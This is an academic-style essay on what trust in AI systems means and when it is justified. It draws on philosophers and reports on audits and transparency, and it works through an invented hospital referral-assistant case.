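But Ryan explicitly limited the paper to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, because more general AI was still speculative. The models of 2026 are far more general, and the OpenAI agent that briefly paused during the attack on Hugging Face seemed to recognise a limit on what it was allowed to do. These developments do not refute Ryan, whose conditions concern feeling and blame, not general ability. A future system that met those conditions could be trustworthy in the full sense, so the meaning of "trust" does not permanently rule out trustworthy AI.

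### Trust without motives

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues accept that AI has no motives but still distinguish trust from reliance. Durán and Pozzi illustrate the distinction with a physician who receives treatment recommendations from an AI system. At first she checks its performance and keeps revising her opinion of it. Once she is ready to rely on it without checking, she has what Ferrario and colleagues call simple trust. If she also believes that the system is trustworthy, she has paradigmatic trust. Simple trust concerns only the physician and requires nothing of the system or its maker.

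This describes a real change in behaviour that also matters between people. A manager who checks every line of a colleague's work does not trust the colleague much. But Durán and Pozzi question why giving up monitoring should turn reliance into something else. Most people never check the lift they take to work, yet they only rely on it.

In the referral case, a clinician who approves forty suggestions without opening a letter has complete simple trust in the assistant, and has just as much on the morning after the faulty update. Ferrario and colleagues can describe this attitude accurately, but they need a separate account of trustworthiness to determine whether the assistant deserves that trust.

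One way to make sense of trustworthy AI is to treat trust in machines and trust in people as different but related notions. In both cases, someone is vulnerable and wants more assurance than a record of good performance. That assurance comes from good will or commitment in people, and could come from properties such as fairness, transparency and openness to human oversight in AI. The European expert group took roughly this approach, and its checklist for trustworthy AI has seven requirements.

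Such a list can identify faults that an overall accuracy figure hides. Suppose the referral assistant is right about 99% of letters but often misjudges those from doctors who write in a second language. The hospital might reasonably call it reliable on average, yet those doctors' patients would have good reason to object. However, some of the seven requirements describe the people around the technology, even though the list is meant to show that the technology itself is trustworthy. Human oversight requires a person with the time and authority to intervene, and accountability requires someone who has to answer for the system.

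Other philosophers argue that AI systems have some agency. According to Durán and Pozzi, Georg Starke and colleagues start from a type of door key once used in Berlin, which nobody can remove from the lock without locking the door. The key helps enforce a house rule, so they consider it an agent in a minimal sense. They argue that if a key can be an agent, so can an AI system, and people can ask whether its "intentions" are good. A system with discriminatory effects, for example, gives people less reason to trust its intentions.

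In *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Chen (2021) defends a middle position between the rational-choice account and fully trustworthy AI. As Durán and Pozzi describe it, AI systems have derived intentionality because they are products of human intentions, and engineers should make them reliable enough to justify people's trust. Durán and Pozzi doubt that minimal agency is the right kind of agency for trust. It is enough for having effects in the world, as a key does when it locks a door, but trust between people also involves responsibility, which a key does not have.

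### Obligations that come from a function

Hatherley compares trusting an AI system to trusting the sun to rise. Unlike the sun, an AI system is made for a purpose and can fail to serve it. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, base their account on this difference. They define trustworthiness, for both people and machines, as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. A trustworthy babysitter, for example, is strongly disposed to watch and feed the children. Simion and Kelp argue that AI systems have obligations too, because they have functions, and a function sets a standard for how a thing should work. A heart that doesn't pump blood is malfunctioning, even though hearts can't have good will or make promises.

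In their view an artefact can acquire a function in two ways:

- **By design:** the maker intended it to do something. A knife has the design function of cutting because its maker meant it to cut.
- **Through its history:** things of its type have done something useful in the past, which helps to explain why they still exist. Philosophers call this an etiological function. Knives have the etiological function of cutting because earlier knives cut well enough for people to keep making them.

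An AI system's design function and its historical function usually coincide. Simion and Kelp imagine an exception, a cancer-diagnosis system designed in a way that leaves it unable to recognise even simple tumours. Such systems continue to exist because they find tumours, so this one fails to do what it should, even though it does everything its designer intended. When the two functions conflict, the historical one takes priority.

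One objection to extending Hawley's account to AI is that if an AI system's only commitments were those in its design, a bad diagnostic system would be as trustworthy as a good one, because each would work as designed. Hawley also thought that people can be trustworthy partly by avoiding commitments they might not meet. That may be good advice for people, but a self-driving car that never accepted an instruction to go anywhere would not be trustworthy.

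Simion and Kelp also use functions to explain why some properties belong on lists of requirements for trustworthy AI. A credit-scoring system should be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. They think a complicated diagnostic system may not need to explain itself to patients, who would understand little of the explanation. But a patient who waited six extra weeks for an appointment because of such a system might still want an explanation.

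Kelp and Simion (2024) answer several objections to their account in *Trustworthy AI*. Fei Song objected that if AI can be trustworthy, it must also be able to betray people, which seems wrong. Kelp and Simion reply with Hawley's sandwich example, in which colleagues expected that the sandwiches *would* come but had no right to expect that they *should* come. On their view, people are betrayed only when the second kind of expectation is violated; otherwise they are merely disappointed. Since an AI system's functions determine what it should do, people are entitled to the second kind of expectation, and it is not obvious that AI cannot betray them. Kelp and Simion add that people ordinarily say they trust a well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck, and that anyone who thinks cars cannot be trusted or distrusted has to explain why so many people are mistaken.

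The reply is only partly convincing, because "should" can mean different things. A heart should beat, but it does not owe this to anyone, and a patient cannot properly resent it for stopping. Dong-yong Choi made the related objection that having a function does not entail an obligation to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion answer that the obligation applies only when a thing is functioning normally in normal conditions, so a car's navigation device that nobody installs has not breached any obligation. Their answer clarifies when the obligation applies but does not show that it is owed to anyone, in the way a doctor's obligation is owed to a patient.

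J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raised a different problem, using the example of YouTube's recommendation system, whose function is to keep people watching. The system might do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and it seems odd to call such a system trustworthy. Kelp and Simion accept that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, though not at preventing conspiracy theories. They compare it to a gangster who promptly carries out the killings his boss orders and is a trustworthy gang member, although his actions are abhorrent. They say morality determines how people should use the system and whether they should modify it, but not how trustworthy it is.

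This is consistent, but it means that "trustworthy" by itself gives a user little information. Suppose hospitals keep buying referral assistants mainly because the assistants clear backlogs quickly. The function that explains their survival might then be speed, and a fast but slightly careless assistant could qualify as trustworthy, even though the patient needs one that judges urgency correctly. Someone other than the assistant has to decide which function matters.

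Kelp and Simion also have a practical reason to want an account on which present AI can be trustworthy. AI systems are much better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, but patients may refuse to rely on systems they do not trust. This is a good reason to tell patients how well the systems perform, but a weaker reason to call the systems "trustworthy", because patients may take the word to mean that somebody cares what happens to them.

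### The people behind the system

The philosopher Margit Sutrop avoids the dilemma by arguing that people who say they trust AI really trust the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Nickel's *Trust in engineering* describes a similar relationship with technology in general, in which people rely directly on artefacts and indirectly trust the engineers who "stand behind" them.

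Durán and Pozzi also discuss a later account of Nickel's that is specific to AI. A physician lets an AI system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery, and so gives it some of her own discretion. She expects the system to work as it should, but the people who made it have the moral obligation to meet that expectation. Durán and Pozzi object that this leaves unclear whether she trusts the AI or its makers. Sutrop's version is clearer, because in it the physician trusts only people.

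On this view, an AI system can still be trustworthy in a derived sense. It must be reliable, and the people and organisations responsible for it must be committed to keeping it reliable and dealing with its failures. "Trustworthy" is then used somewhat like "healthy" in "healthy food". Food has no health of its own, but people call it healthy because of its effect on those who eat it.

Ryan reaches almost the same position as Sutrop but rejects the term "trustworthy AI". In Ryan's examples, an eBay customer relies on the website and its algorithms but trusts the company to deal with fraud, and a passenger who gets poor service on a flight can resent the airline without resenting any particular employee. Ryan thinks these examples show that people can trust organisations, but not that they can trust the technology those organisations use. Sutrop would agree, so they differ mostly over whether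 "trustworthy AI" is a harmless abbreviation or a misleading one.

Durán and Pozzi raise a more substantial objection. Systems that learn can behave in ways their makers did not foresee, so a failure is not always clearly a breach of trust by the makers. The reply to Matthias's argument about control also applies here. A developer cannot promise that a model will judge every letter correctly, but it can control its own conduct, so it can promise to test each update, warn its customers and correct errors that they report.

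It is harder to say whom the patient should trust when four organisations share the work. Song suggests trusting the whole network of people and machines, provided that the people have good will and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion reply that such a network could still inflict systemic injustice on some people. The referral case supports their doubt. Before the update, the assistant and the scheduling agent both worked well and everyone involved could have had good will, so the network could have passed Song's test. But nobody had the job of retesting the assistant when the model changed. A network deserves trust only if its members' commitments also fit together.

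### A tool whose maker has vanished

A second invented case shows further differences between the positions. A clinic uses a program that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The company that made the program dissolved years ago, and nobody has the source code. The program runs on the clinic's own computer and never changes. Ten years of records show that it misses fewer cases than specialists do.

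| Position | Referral assistant before the update | Eye program | Who must stand behind the system for it to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cannot be trustworthy | Reliable, not trustworthy | Reliable, not trustworthy | Does not arise, since only people and organisations can be trustworthy |
| Simple trust (Ferrario and colleagues) | The clinician trusts it after ceasing to check | The clinic trusts it after ceasing to check | Nobody, since simple trust does not require trustworthiness |
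| Function (Simion and Kelp) | Trustworthy at judging urgency, if that is its function | Trustworthy at finding eye disease | Nobody |
| Derived trustworthiness (Sutrop) | Reliable, but doubtfully trustworthy | Depends on whether the clinic takes responsibility for it | An identifiable person or organisation |

Simion and Kelp's account explains well why the assistant is less trustworthy the morning after the update, even before it makes its first mistake, because its disposition to judge letters correctly has already weakened. On the derived view, something was already wrong months earlier, because the assistant's good results depended on a model that the developer could change at any time, and nobody had undertaken to check the consequences. Someone could have found this weakness in time to correct it by asking about the people behind the assistant, but not by looking only at how the assistant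 behaved.

The eye program is harder for the derived view to explain. It seems odd to say that the program became less trustworthy on the day its maker went out of business, when nothing in it had changed. People still cross bridges whose builders died centuries ago, but an authority inspects those bridges and closes them if cracks appear. The clinic can do the same for the eye program by testing it every year on new photographs and withdrawing it if a new camera makes it unreliable. The program can therefore be trustworthy in the derived sense without its maker, as long as someone else has taken over the maker's role.

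Suppose a person finds a copy of the program online and uses it at home, with no clinic involved. For Simion and Kelp, the program is as trustworthy as before, provided it works as well on the person's own photographs. On the derived view, the person is only relying on it. If it misses the disease, the person may be unlucky or may have been imprudent, but nobody has broken a commitment to them. The derived view seems to describe the case better, and it doesn't imply that using the program was foolish, since a reliable tool can be worth using even if nobody takes responsibility for it.

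These positions also have different consequences for responsibility. Simple trust requires no responsible party, so a hospital could trust the referral assistant completely in this sense even if nobody would answer for its mistakes. On Simion and Kelp's view, the assistant has an obligation, but it cannot explain or compensate for a breach, so the hospital would still need rules about who must. On the derived view, the real objects of trust are the responsible people and organisations, so a hospital that calls its assistant trustworthy is making a claim about them, and the patient can ask who they are and what they have undertaken to do.

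## What makes trust in an AI system justified

A hospital can postpone the question of whether software is the kind of thing that can properly be trusted, but it has to decide whether to keep using the referral assistant. That decision depends on whether what the hospital knows about the assistant and the companies behind it is a good enough reason to rely on them.

### Good reasons and good luck

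Justified trust can be misplaced, and well-placed trust can rest on poor reasons, so there are four combinations.

| | The object deserves trust | The object does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reasons** | A clinic trusts its eye program after ten years of good records | Patients trust a psychiatrist who never qualified as a doctor |
| **Poor reasons** | A user trusts an accurate model because its screen looks professional | A user trusts a medical chatbot that learned from amateurs because it sounds confident |

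Durán and Pozzi describe the real case of Zholia Alemi, who fraudulently practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients' trust was misplaced but not careless, because they could reasonably assume that somebody had checked her degree.

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of a similar chatbot. That chatbot learned from a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss medical problems, and its advice sounds convincing but is unsafe.

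People can also be wrong to withhold trust. Durán and Pozzi give the example of prejudice, which can lead someone to distrust a competent and honest person because of their race or gender. Experience with an older version of an AI system can have a similar effect. A clinician who used a poor referral assistant three years ago may refuse a much better version today.

Manzini and colleagues think that whether trust is well placed is what ultimately matters, but they concentrate on justified trust because people can act only on the evidence they have. They call trust justified when the evidence permits it, even if the evidence does not require it. A patient who has seen excellent results for the assistant can still reasonably ask for a person to read the letter.

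### Trusted to do what

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) argues that it is too vague to say, as the hospital might, that one trusts an AI system to be correct. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right only half the time, and a loan officer learns that it is usually right about one group of applicants and usually wrong about another. The officer can now trust the model for the first group, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

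Jacovi and colleagues conclude that people trust an AI model to keep a particular contract, meaning a stated or unstated expectation about what it will do and in what circumstances. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model if they believe it can do so and accept being vulnerable to its mistakes. Trust requires the person to risk something, so asking volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust.

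Jacovi and colleagues want every discussion of trust in AI to make the contract explicit. The referral assistant's contract might be to recognise at least 99% of urgent letters about adult patients from local family doctors. The hospital could have good evidence that the assistant meets this contract but none about letters about children. They suggest taking other contracts, such as privacy and fairness, from the European requirements for trustworthy AI. Each of these contracts needs its own tests.

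One reason they give for the word "contract" is that it implies the developer is obliged to keep the agreement. But their definition of trustworthiness does not depend on that obligation, because it concerns only what the model can do.

Trust in a model is called warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. An experimenter can test for this by measuring how much people trust a model, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If their trust hasn't changed, it was unwarranted. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both accurate models and polished interfaces, so the two often occur together. But a user who was won over by the interface would trust the model just as much if it became less accurate. That trust is unwarranted, even though it does the user no harm while the model stays accurate.

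In the referral case, the hospital's trust stayed the same when the update made the assistant worse. If the hospital reviews missed urgent cases every month, its trust will eventually fall, so its trust depends somewhat on the assistant's quality. Jacovi and colleagues do not specify how quickly trust has to respond to a change in quality, but a response that takes a month does little to help a patient who needs an urgent appointment.

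Warranted trust also differs from justified trust because it depends on what caused the trust, not on the person's reasons for it. A convincing forged test report would give the hospital a good reason to trust the assistant, but the assistant's quality would not have caused that trust. An experienced clinician, by contrast, may have learned to feel uneasy about the assistant's bad suggestions without being able to say why. Her trust depends on the assistant's quality, even though she cannot give reasons for it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the related point that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

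### Trusting a system that nobody can inspect

Inspecting the language model would not tell the hospital how the assistant will behave, so the hospital needs another kind of evidence. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) addresses a similar problem with computer simulations. A simulation can involve far more steps than any person could follow. If scientists had to check every step, they would never be justified in believing the results.

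Their solution, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce many more true results than false ones. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck.

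Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a process is reliable. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly carries out its design, and validation compares its results with the world. The referral assistant's integrator could verify that the software never drops the word "urgent" from a letter, and validate its suggestions against what specialists later found.

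Another source is robustness analysis, which looks for a result that several differently built models share. One of their examples compares two simulations of an epidemic, one of individual people in Italy and one of movement between whole populations. The remaining sources are a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

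Robustness analysis may be less informative for AI products. Agreement between two referral assistants about a letter is good evidence only if they would not both make the same mistake. They might well make the same mistake if their integrators built them on the same model.

Many people would prefer to base their trust on an explanation of how the system works, but Durán and Pozzi point out that software usually has to produce that explanation. A tool might report that the assistant classified a case as routine because of a particular phrase, but the tool could be mistaken or biased. A second tool used to check the first could have the same problems.

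Durán and Formanek acknowledge that computational reliabilism has a regress of its own. A simulation that needs random numbers is unreliable if its random-number generator is faulty, so trust in the result depends on a chain of reliable processes. They leave open where the chain ends. In medicine, the chain can often end with an outcome that doesn't depend on the software, such as whether the patient turned out to have cancer.

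Durán and Formanek also depart from Goldman by expecting researchers to have reasons for thinking that their methods are reliable. On Goldman's theory, a reliable process justifies a belief even if the believer has no idea that it is reliable. The hospital's trust would then have stopped being justified the moment the update made the assistant unreliable, although nobody there could have known. This makes justified trust almost the same as well-placed trust. Requiring reasons brings the theory closer to the ordinary idea that justification depends on the information a person has.

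A good record is also evidence only about the system that produced it. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) argues that a retrained AI system is still the same system only if it performs the same technical function, meets the same criteria of trustworthiness and remains trustworthy to a compatible degree. By this standard, the referral assistant may have become a different system overnight while keeping its name. The hospital therefore cannot use the old record to show that the new version is good until someone has tested that version, because whether the record applies depends on how good the new version is.

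High reliability can be a poor reason to act on a system's output. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from their facial features with 95% accuracy. A judge who sent people to prison on this basis would violate their rights, however accurate the network was.

### Competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues ask for evidence about more than reliability. They discuss AI assistants that plan and act for a user, and distinguish trust in the assistant from trust in its developer. In each case, the user expects competence (the ability to do the job) and alignment (a fit with the user's values and interests). The table applies their scheme to the referral assistant.

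| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant** | Does it recognise urgent letters? | Does it rank patients by medical need, or in whatever way clears the backlog fastest? |
| **Developer** | Can the company test an update properly? | Would the company delay a profitable update to protect patients? |

They admit that the term "developer" simplifies a supply chain in which one company may build on another's model. The hospital would also have to ask the questions in the second row about the integrator.

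Tests of competence can miss a failure of alignment. In one example, a user believes that an assistant books holidays to suit the user's preferences, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for privileged access. The assistant may book every flight without a mistake, so the user would need to know how the developer makes money to see the problem.

They propose gathering evidence at three levels:

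- **Design:** tests of the assistant before and after release, including studies of whether features such as a friendly manner lead users to overestimate it.
- **Organisational practice:** the developer's published commitments, internal reviews, monitoring, and testing by staff who work independently of those building the assistant.
- **Outside governance:** checks by regulators, auditors, standards bodies and professional bodies.

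Evidence about an assistant's design is not enough to justify trust, because developers cannot foresee every way people will use it. Evidence about the developer's practices is not enough either, because companies have commercial interests and may have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. Manzini and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a case in which a company betrayed its customers' trust. All six worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and they called for outside checks on companies like their own employer.

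They argue that good documentation can largely replace the need to trust a developer directly, but that it is a sign of trustworthiness, not proof. They leave open how much testing is enough. The answer should depend partly on how much harm an error would do. Missing an urgent letter is usually worse than giving a routine patient an early appointment, so the hospital needs stronger evidence that the system rarely misses urgent letters.

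Research helps most with the first level. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two major AI ethics conferences and found that researchers focused on technical qualities such as robustness and paid less attention to the social and institutional setting.

### Chains of trust

The patient in the referral case cannot gather any of this evidence. The patient trusts the clinician, who trusts the integrator, which trusts the developer. *Towards trustworthy medical AI ecosystems* (Herzog, Blank and Stahl, 2024) describes such a chain with three parties. If A finds B trustworthy, and C, who may be a patient, finds A trustworthy, then A's opinion gives C a reason to trust B.

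C still has to be able to judge whether A is trustworthy, and A may be wrong about B. Herzog and colleagues therefore want A to help C judge B more directly, for example by explaining technical evidence in terms C can understand. A can also require B to behave in certain ways. In the referral case, the clinician could tell the patient how often the assistant misses urgent letters, and the hospital could require the integrator to retest it after every update. A chain can also fail because A is right about B but cannot convince C, or because the technology changes faster than anyone can assess it.

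An invented calculation shows how much an endorsement is worth. Suppose that 70% of referral assistants on the market are sound. An assessor passes 95% of the sound ones but also passes 30% of the unsound ones. Of 1,000 assistants, 700 are sound and 300 are not, so the assessor passes 665 sound assistants and 90 unsound ones. The probability that an assistant with a pass is sound is therefore

0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.665 / 0.755 ≈ 0.88.

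A second, independent assessor with the same error rates then examines the 755 assistants that passed. This assessor passes about 632 of the 665 sound ones and 27 of the 90 unsound ones, which raises the probability that a passing assistant is sound to about 0.96. If the second assessor copies the first, all 755 pass again and the probability stays at 0.88.

| What the patient learns | Probability that the assistant is sound |
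|---|---|
| Nothing about this assistant | 0.70 |
| One assessor passed it | 0.88 |
| Two independent assessors passed it | 0.96 |
| Two assessors passed it, but the second copied the first | 0.88 |
| Two assessors passed it, but the second copies half the time | 0.92 |
| The company hired two independent assessors and would announce a pass from either while hiding any failure | 0.82 |
| The clinician says it passed, but gives the true verdict only half the time and otherwise reassures everyone | 0.78 |

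Independence here means that the assessors' mistakes are unrelated. Two assessors who have never met can still make the same mistake if they use the same set of test letters. Likewise, a psychiatrist's long career is weak evidence that she is qualified if each employer assumed that an earlier one had checked her degree.

The sixth row shows why it matters who controls publication. An unsound assistant has a 30% chance of passing one assessment but a 51% chance of passing at least one of two. A patient who hears only about passes should therefore give them less weight. Failures are very informative in this example, since an assistant that fails its only assessment has a 14% chance of being sound.

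### What outsiders can find out

Independent audits of AI companies are still new. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said in December 2026 that AI companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already been discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came up with the idea and modelled it on the body that oversees American stockbrokers.

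Whether these audits will justify trust depends on what the auditors can publish. In October, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to control what independent evaluators published about them. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. Some cuts are reasonable, since a report could reveal a security weakness. But if a company can also remove an unfavourable conclusion, readers should treat a favourable report like the hand-picked pass in the sixth row. An auditor could reduce the problem by stating publicly whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

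*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, compares AI auditors to accounting firms. The comparison holds for independence, but AI auditors have fewer long-established standards to check against than accountants do. Krywko also reports, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

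Companies that sell AI to businesses often point to assurance schemes such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how an organisation protects information. Such a certificate could be good evidence that the integrator keeps patients' letters safe, but not that the referral assistant judges urgency correctly, which is a different contract.

Safety reports give more information about the AI itself, but they are uneven. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about 30 widely used AI agents as of the end of 2025. They found none for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety test results, and only three agents had documented third-party testing. Only four had a safety report that covered the agent itself, not just its underlying model.

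Agents that businesses use to automate their work had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. An outside firm had tested the security of one such agent, HubSpot's Breeze, but HubSpot did not publish the method or the results. Staufer and colleagues also point out that the company selling such a product cannot anticipate every use, while its customer cannot inspect the model. The integrator and the hospital are in the same position. Outsiders may know even less about specialised products such as a referral assistant, which the index leaves out.

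By one measure, companies now disclose less about the underlying models than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about their data, models and effects on society.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score in 2023 | 37 |
| Average score in 2024 | 58 |
| Average score in 2025 | 41 |
| Highest in 2025 | 95 (IBM) |
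| Lowest in 2025 | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) |

The fall from 2024 to 2025 occurred partly because the researchers changed the indicators, tightened several of them and scored four companies for the first time. But companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

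Most companies publish test results for their models, but Wan and colleagues found that they often reveal too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that saw the questions during training can score well from memory, so its score is weak evidence of how it will handle a new letter.

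A high transparency score shows that outsiders have something to examine, but not that the model is good, since a company could document a poor model thoroughly. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found uneven progress among 13 organisations in documenting the effects of their models, while companies were increasingly sharing information in private. A regulator that sees private evidence can have justified trust in a model, but everyone else has to trust the regulator.

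More information is not always more useful. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should first ask who will use a disclosure and for which decisions. A report on whether a model could help someone build a weapon matters to a government, but a patient needs to know how often the referral assistant misses urgent cases and when somebody last checked.

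The hospital can get the best evidence on that point by running its own test of the assistant on old letters whose outcomes it knows. It would need many letters, because even if the assistant recognised all of 300 urgent ones, the hospital could be 95% confident only that the assistant misses fewer than about one in a hundred. The hospital would also have to repeat the test after each update, so somebody would have to tell it when the model changed.

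### Conditions for justified trust

Together, these accounts suggest eight conditions. The first six do not refer to responsibility. How strictly each condition applies depends on what the person stands to lose. Someone who relies on others for the evidence needs good reason to think that those people have met the conditions.

| Condition | Does it mention responsibility? |
|---|---|
| 1. It is clear what the system is trusted to do, and in what circumstances | No |
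| 2. There is good evidence that the system does this, from cases like those it will meet | No |
| 3. The evidence applies to the current version | No |
| 4. The methods that produced the evidence are themselves known to be sound | No |
| 5. If the system became worse, those who trust it would find out soon enough to act | No |
| 6. Endorsements come from competent assessors who work independently and can report failures | No |
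| 7. There is evidence that the system and the organisations behind it are aligned with the interests of those who depend on them | Partly, because an organisation's alignment includes its commitments |
| 8. An outside body can hold those organisations to account, and people who suffer harm can seek redress | Yes |

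## Whether justified trust requires that someone be answerable

A referral assistant could meet the first six of these conditions, which all concern evidence, even if nobody had agreed to answer for its mistakes. Some philosophers think that trust in it would still lack something. Their claims combine into an argument that links responsibility to trust:

1. Trust in an AI system is justified only if the person who trusts has good reason to think that competent people, who respond to being relied on, stand behind it.
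2. A person has good reason to think this only if it is settled and discoverable who answers for the system.
3. As ecosystems grow, it is less often settled and discoverable who answers for a system.
4. Therefore, as ecosystems grow, trust in AI systems is less often justified.

The premises make answerability necessary for justified trust, so they set only an upper limit on how often trust is justified. Suppose someone clearly answers for 80 of every 100 simple AI products, and 40 of the 100 also have good test results. Among complex products, the number with clear answerability might fall to 60 while better testing raises the number with both to 50. The conclusion that trust is less often justified in complex products therefore holds only if the other grounds for trust do not improve enough to offset the loss of answerability.

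### People who respond to being relied on

The claim that trust needs people behind the system comes from a view about what trust is for. Pepijn Al's *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* builds on Karen Jones's idea that trust makes it less risky to depend on others, because people can respond to being trusted. Telling a friend a secret signals that you are counting on them, which a trustworthy friend treats as an extra reason to keep quiet. Counting on a car does not make it less likely to break down. Like Sutrop, Al concludes that people should place their trust in the people behind AI systems, who can change their behaviour when someone blames them.

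*(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023), the journal article he summarises there, makes this claim only about narrow AI. A current language model may answer differently when a user writes that a patient's safety depends on the answer, so some AI systems are not obviously like a car in this respect. But the patient in the referral case does not send the assistant any such message and may not know that the assistant exists.

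Pepijn Al applies the same standard to institutions. In his view, a hospital whose staff are indifferent to their patients' trust cannot be trustworthy, even if it delivers perfect care. Yet a patient would have good reason to choose this hospital over one with devoted staff but mediocre care. Al could agree, and say that the patient is relying on the hospital rather than trusting it.

The example suggests, against the premise, that a proven record may be enough for justified trust. The clinic with the eye program has ten years of results, and on a reliabilist view those results could justify its belief in the program's findings whether or not anyone is answerable for the program. Kelp and Simion add that the properties that make a technology trustworthy differ from those that make the surrounding social system trustworthy. They find equating the two nearly as doubtful as equating trust in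 a prison system with trust in a prisoner.

They are right that these are different objects of trust, but one can still be evidence about the other. If a prison lets a man out for the day after a careful assessment, his employer has some reason to expect him to go back in the evening. Likewise, a patient who knows that a competent team retests the assistant after every update has a reason to expect good suggestions from it next month. The assistant's past record alone does not provide that reason, because the developer may have replaced the tested version by then.

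The doctoral thesis *Trusting as a Moral Act* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. It grounds trust in moral responsibility but allows that people can trust AI systems as socio-technical tools. Such a tool's trustworthiness depends partly on how the people behind it present its abilities. If the integrator began advertising the referral assistant as suitable for children's letters without having tested it on any, the assistant would become less trustworthy even though its software had not changed.

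The premise that justified trust requires someone to be answerable is therefore false if trust means only reliance, and true almost by definition if trust is meant in the fuller sense. It matters in practice when the people behind a system provide something that its record cannot, such as attention to changes, to unusual cases and to anyone the system harms.

### Who vouches for the record

A more radical argument holds that a machine's output cannot justify a belief until a person vouches for it. Its proponents describe a "testimony gap", which they compare to the responsibility gap. They start from Robert Brandom's account of assertion, on which anyone who asserts something commits to defending it with reasons and accepting its consequences. They argue that a machine cannot make this commitment because it cannot be responsible for anything, so when the referral assistant displays the word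 "routine", it has not testified to anything.

Brandom's example is a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as an engineer can infer from a light sensor that a lamp is on. But the parrot does not understand that a red thing must be coloured and cannot be green, and nobody could criticise it for a mistake. The listener draws the conclusion and is responsible for it.

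On this view, people rarely notice the gap because a manufacturer, a regulator or an experienced colleague has usually vouched for a machine's outputs before they use it. Whoever vouches remains responsible, and cannot discharge that responsibility by replying that "the machine said so". This can be unjust when, for example, a clinician must vouch for suggestions that the hospital gives them no time to check. The clinician is then in a "moral crumple zone", held responsible for errors they had little chance to catch.

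The parrot example gives considerable support to the view that a record is enough, because a reliable connection between the squawk and red things is grounds for a conclusion. In the same way, the clinic can infer from ten years of results that disease is probably present. But the patients have not seen those results. They believe the program works because somebody at the clinic told them so. This is testimony, and the person who gave it can be wrong, careless or dishonest.

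This supports a different version of the first premise, that anyone who relies on second-hand evidence, as nearly everyone does, needs good reason to trust the people who vouch for it. The eye program showed that those people need not be the system's makers. The developer of a language model cannot vouch for a referral assistant it has never tested.

### Four things that answerability can supply

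Cranefield and Oren's survey finds that accountability serves several purposes, including controlling those who hold power, obtaining explanations, helping organisations learn, showing competence and securing remedies. It mentions ancient Athens as an early example. Elected officials there had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. Those who failed could face a trial, with exile and death among the possible penalties. Answerability can supply four things to someone deciding whether to trust an AI system.

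| What answerability can supply | In the referral case | What else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A motive for care beforehand | The integrator retests the assistant because it would have to explain a failure | Professional pride, competition, technical controls |
| Evidence of care | The integrator shows its test records to the hospital | Tests by outsiders |
| Someone to question | The patient can ask why the appointment was six weeks late | Very little |
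| Repair afterwards | The hospital offers treatment and compensation and changes the process | An insurance fund, for the money |

A person who can be questioned is hard to replace. The patient might learn more about the delay from a log file than from any director, but a log file cannot acknowledge that the patient is entitled to ask. On Kiener's view, the person who answers describes their precautions and also reaffirms the values they share with the person harmed. If they refuse to answer, they add what philosophers call an expressive harm, the disrespect of treating someone's injury as nobody's concern.

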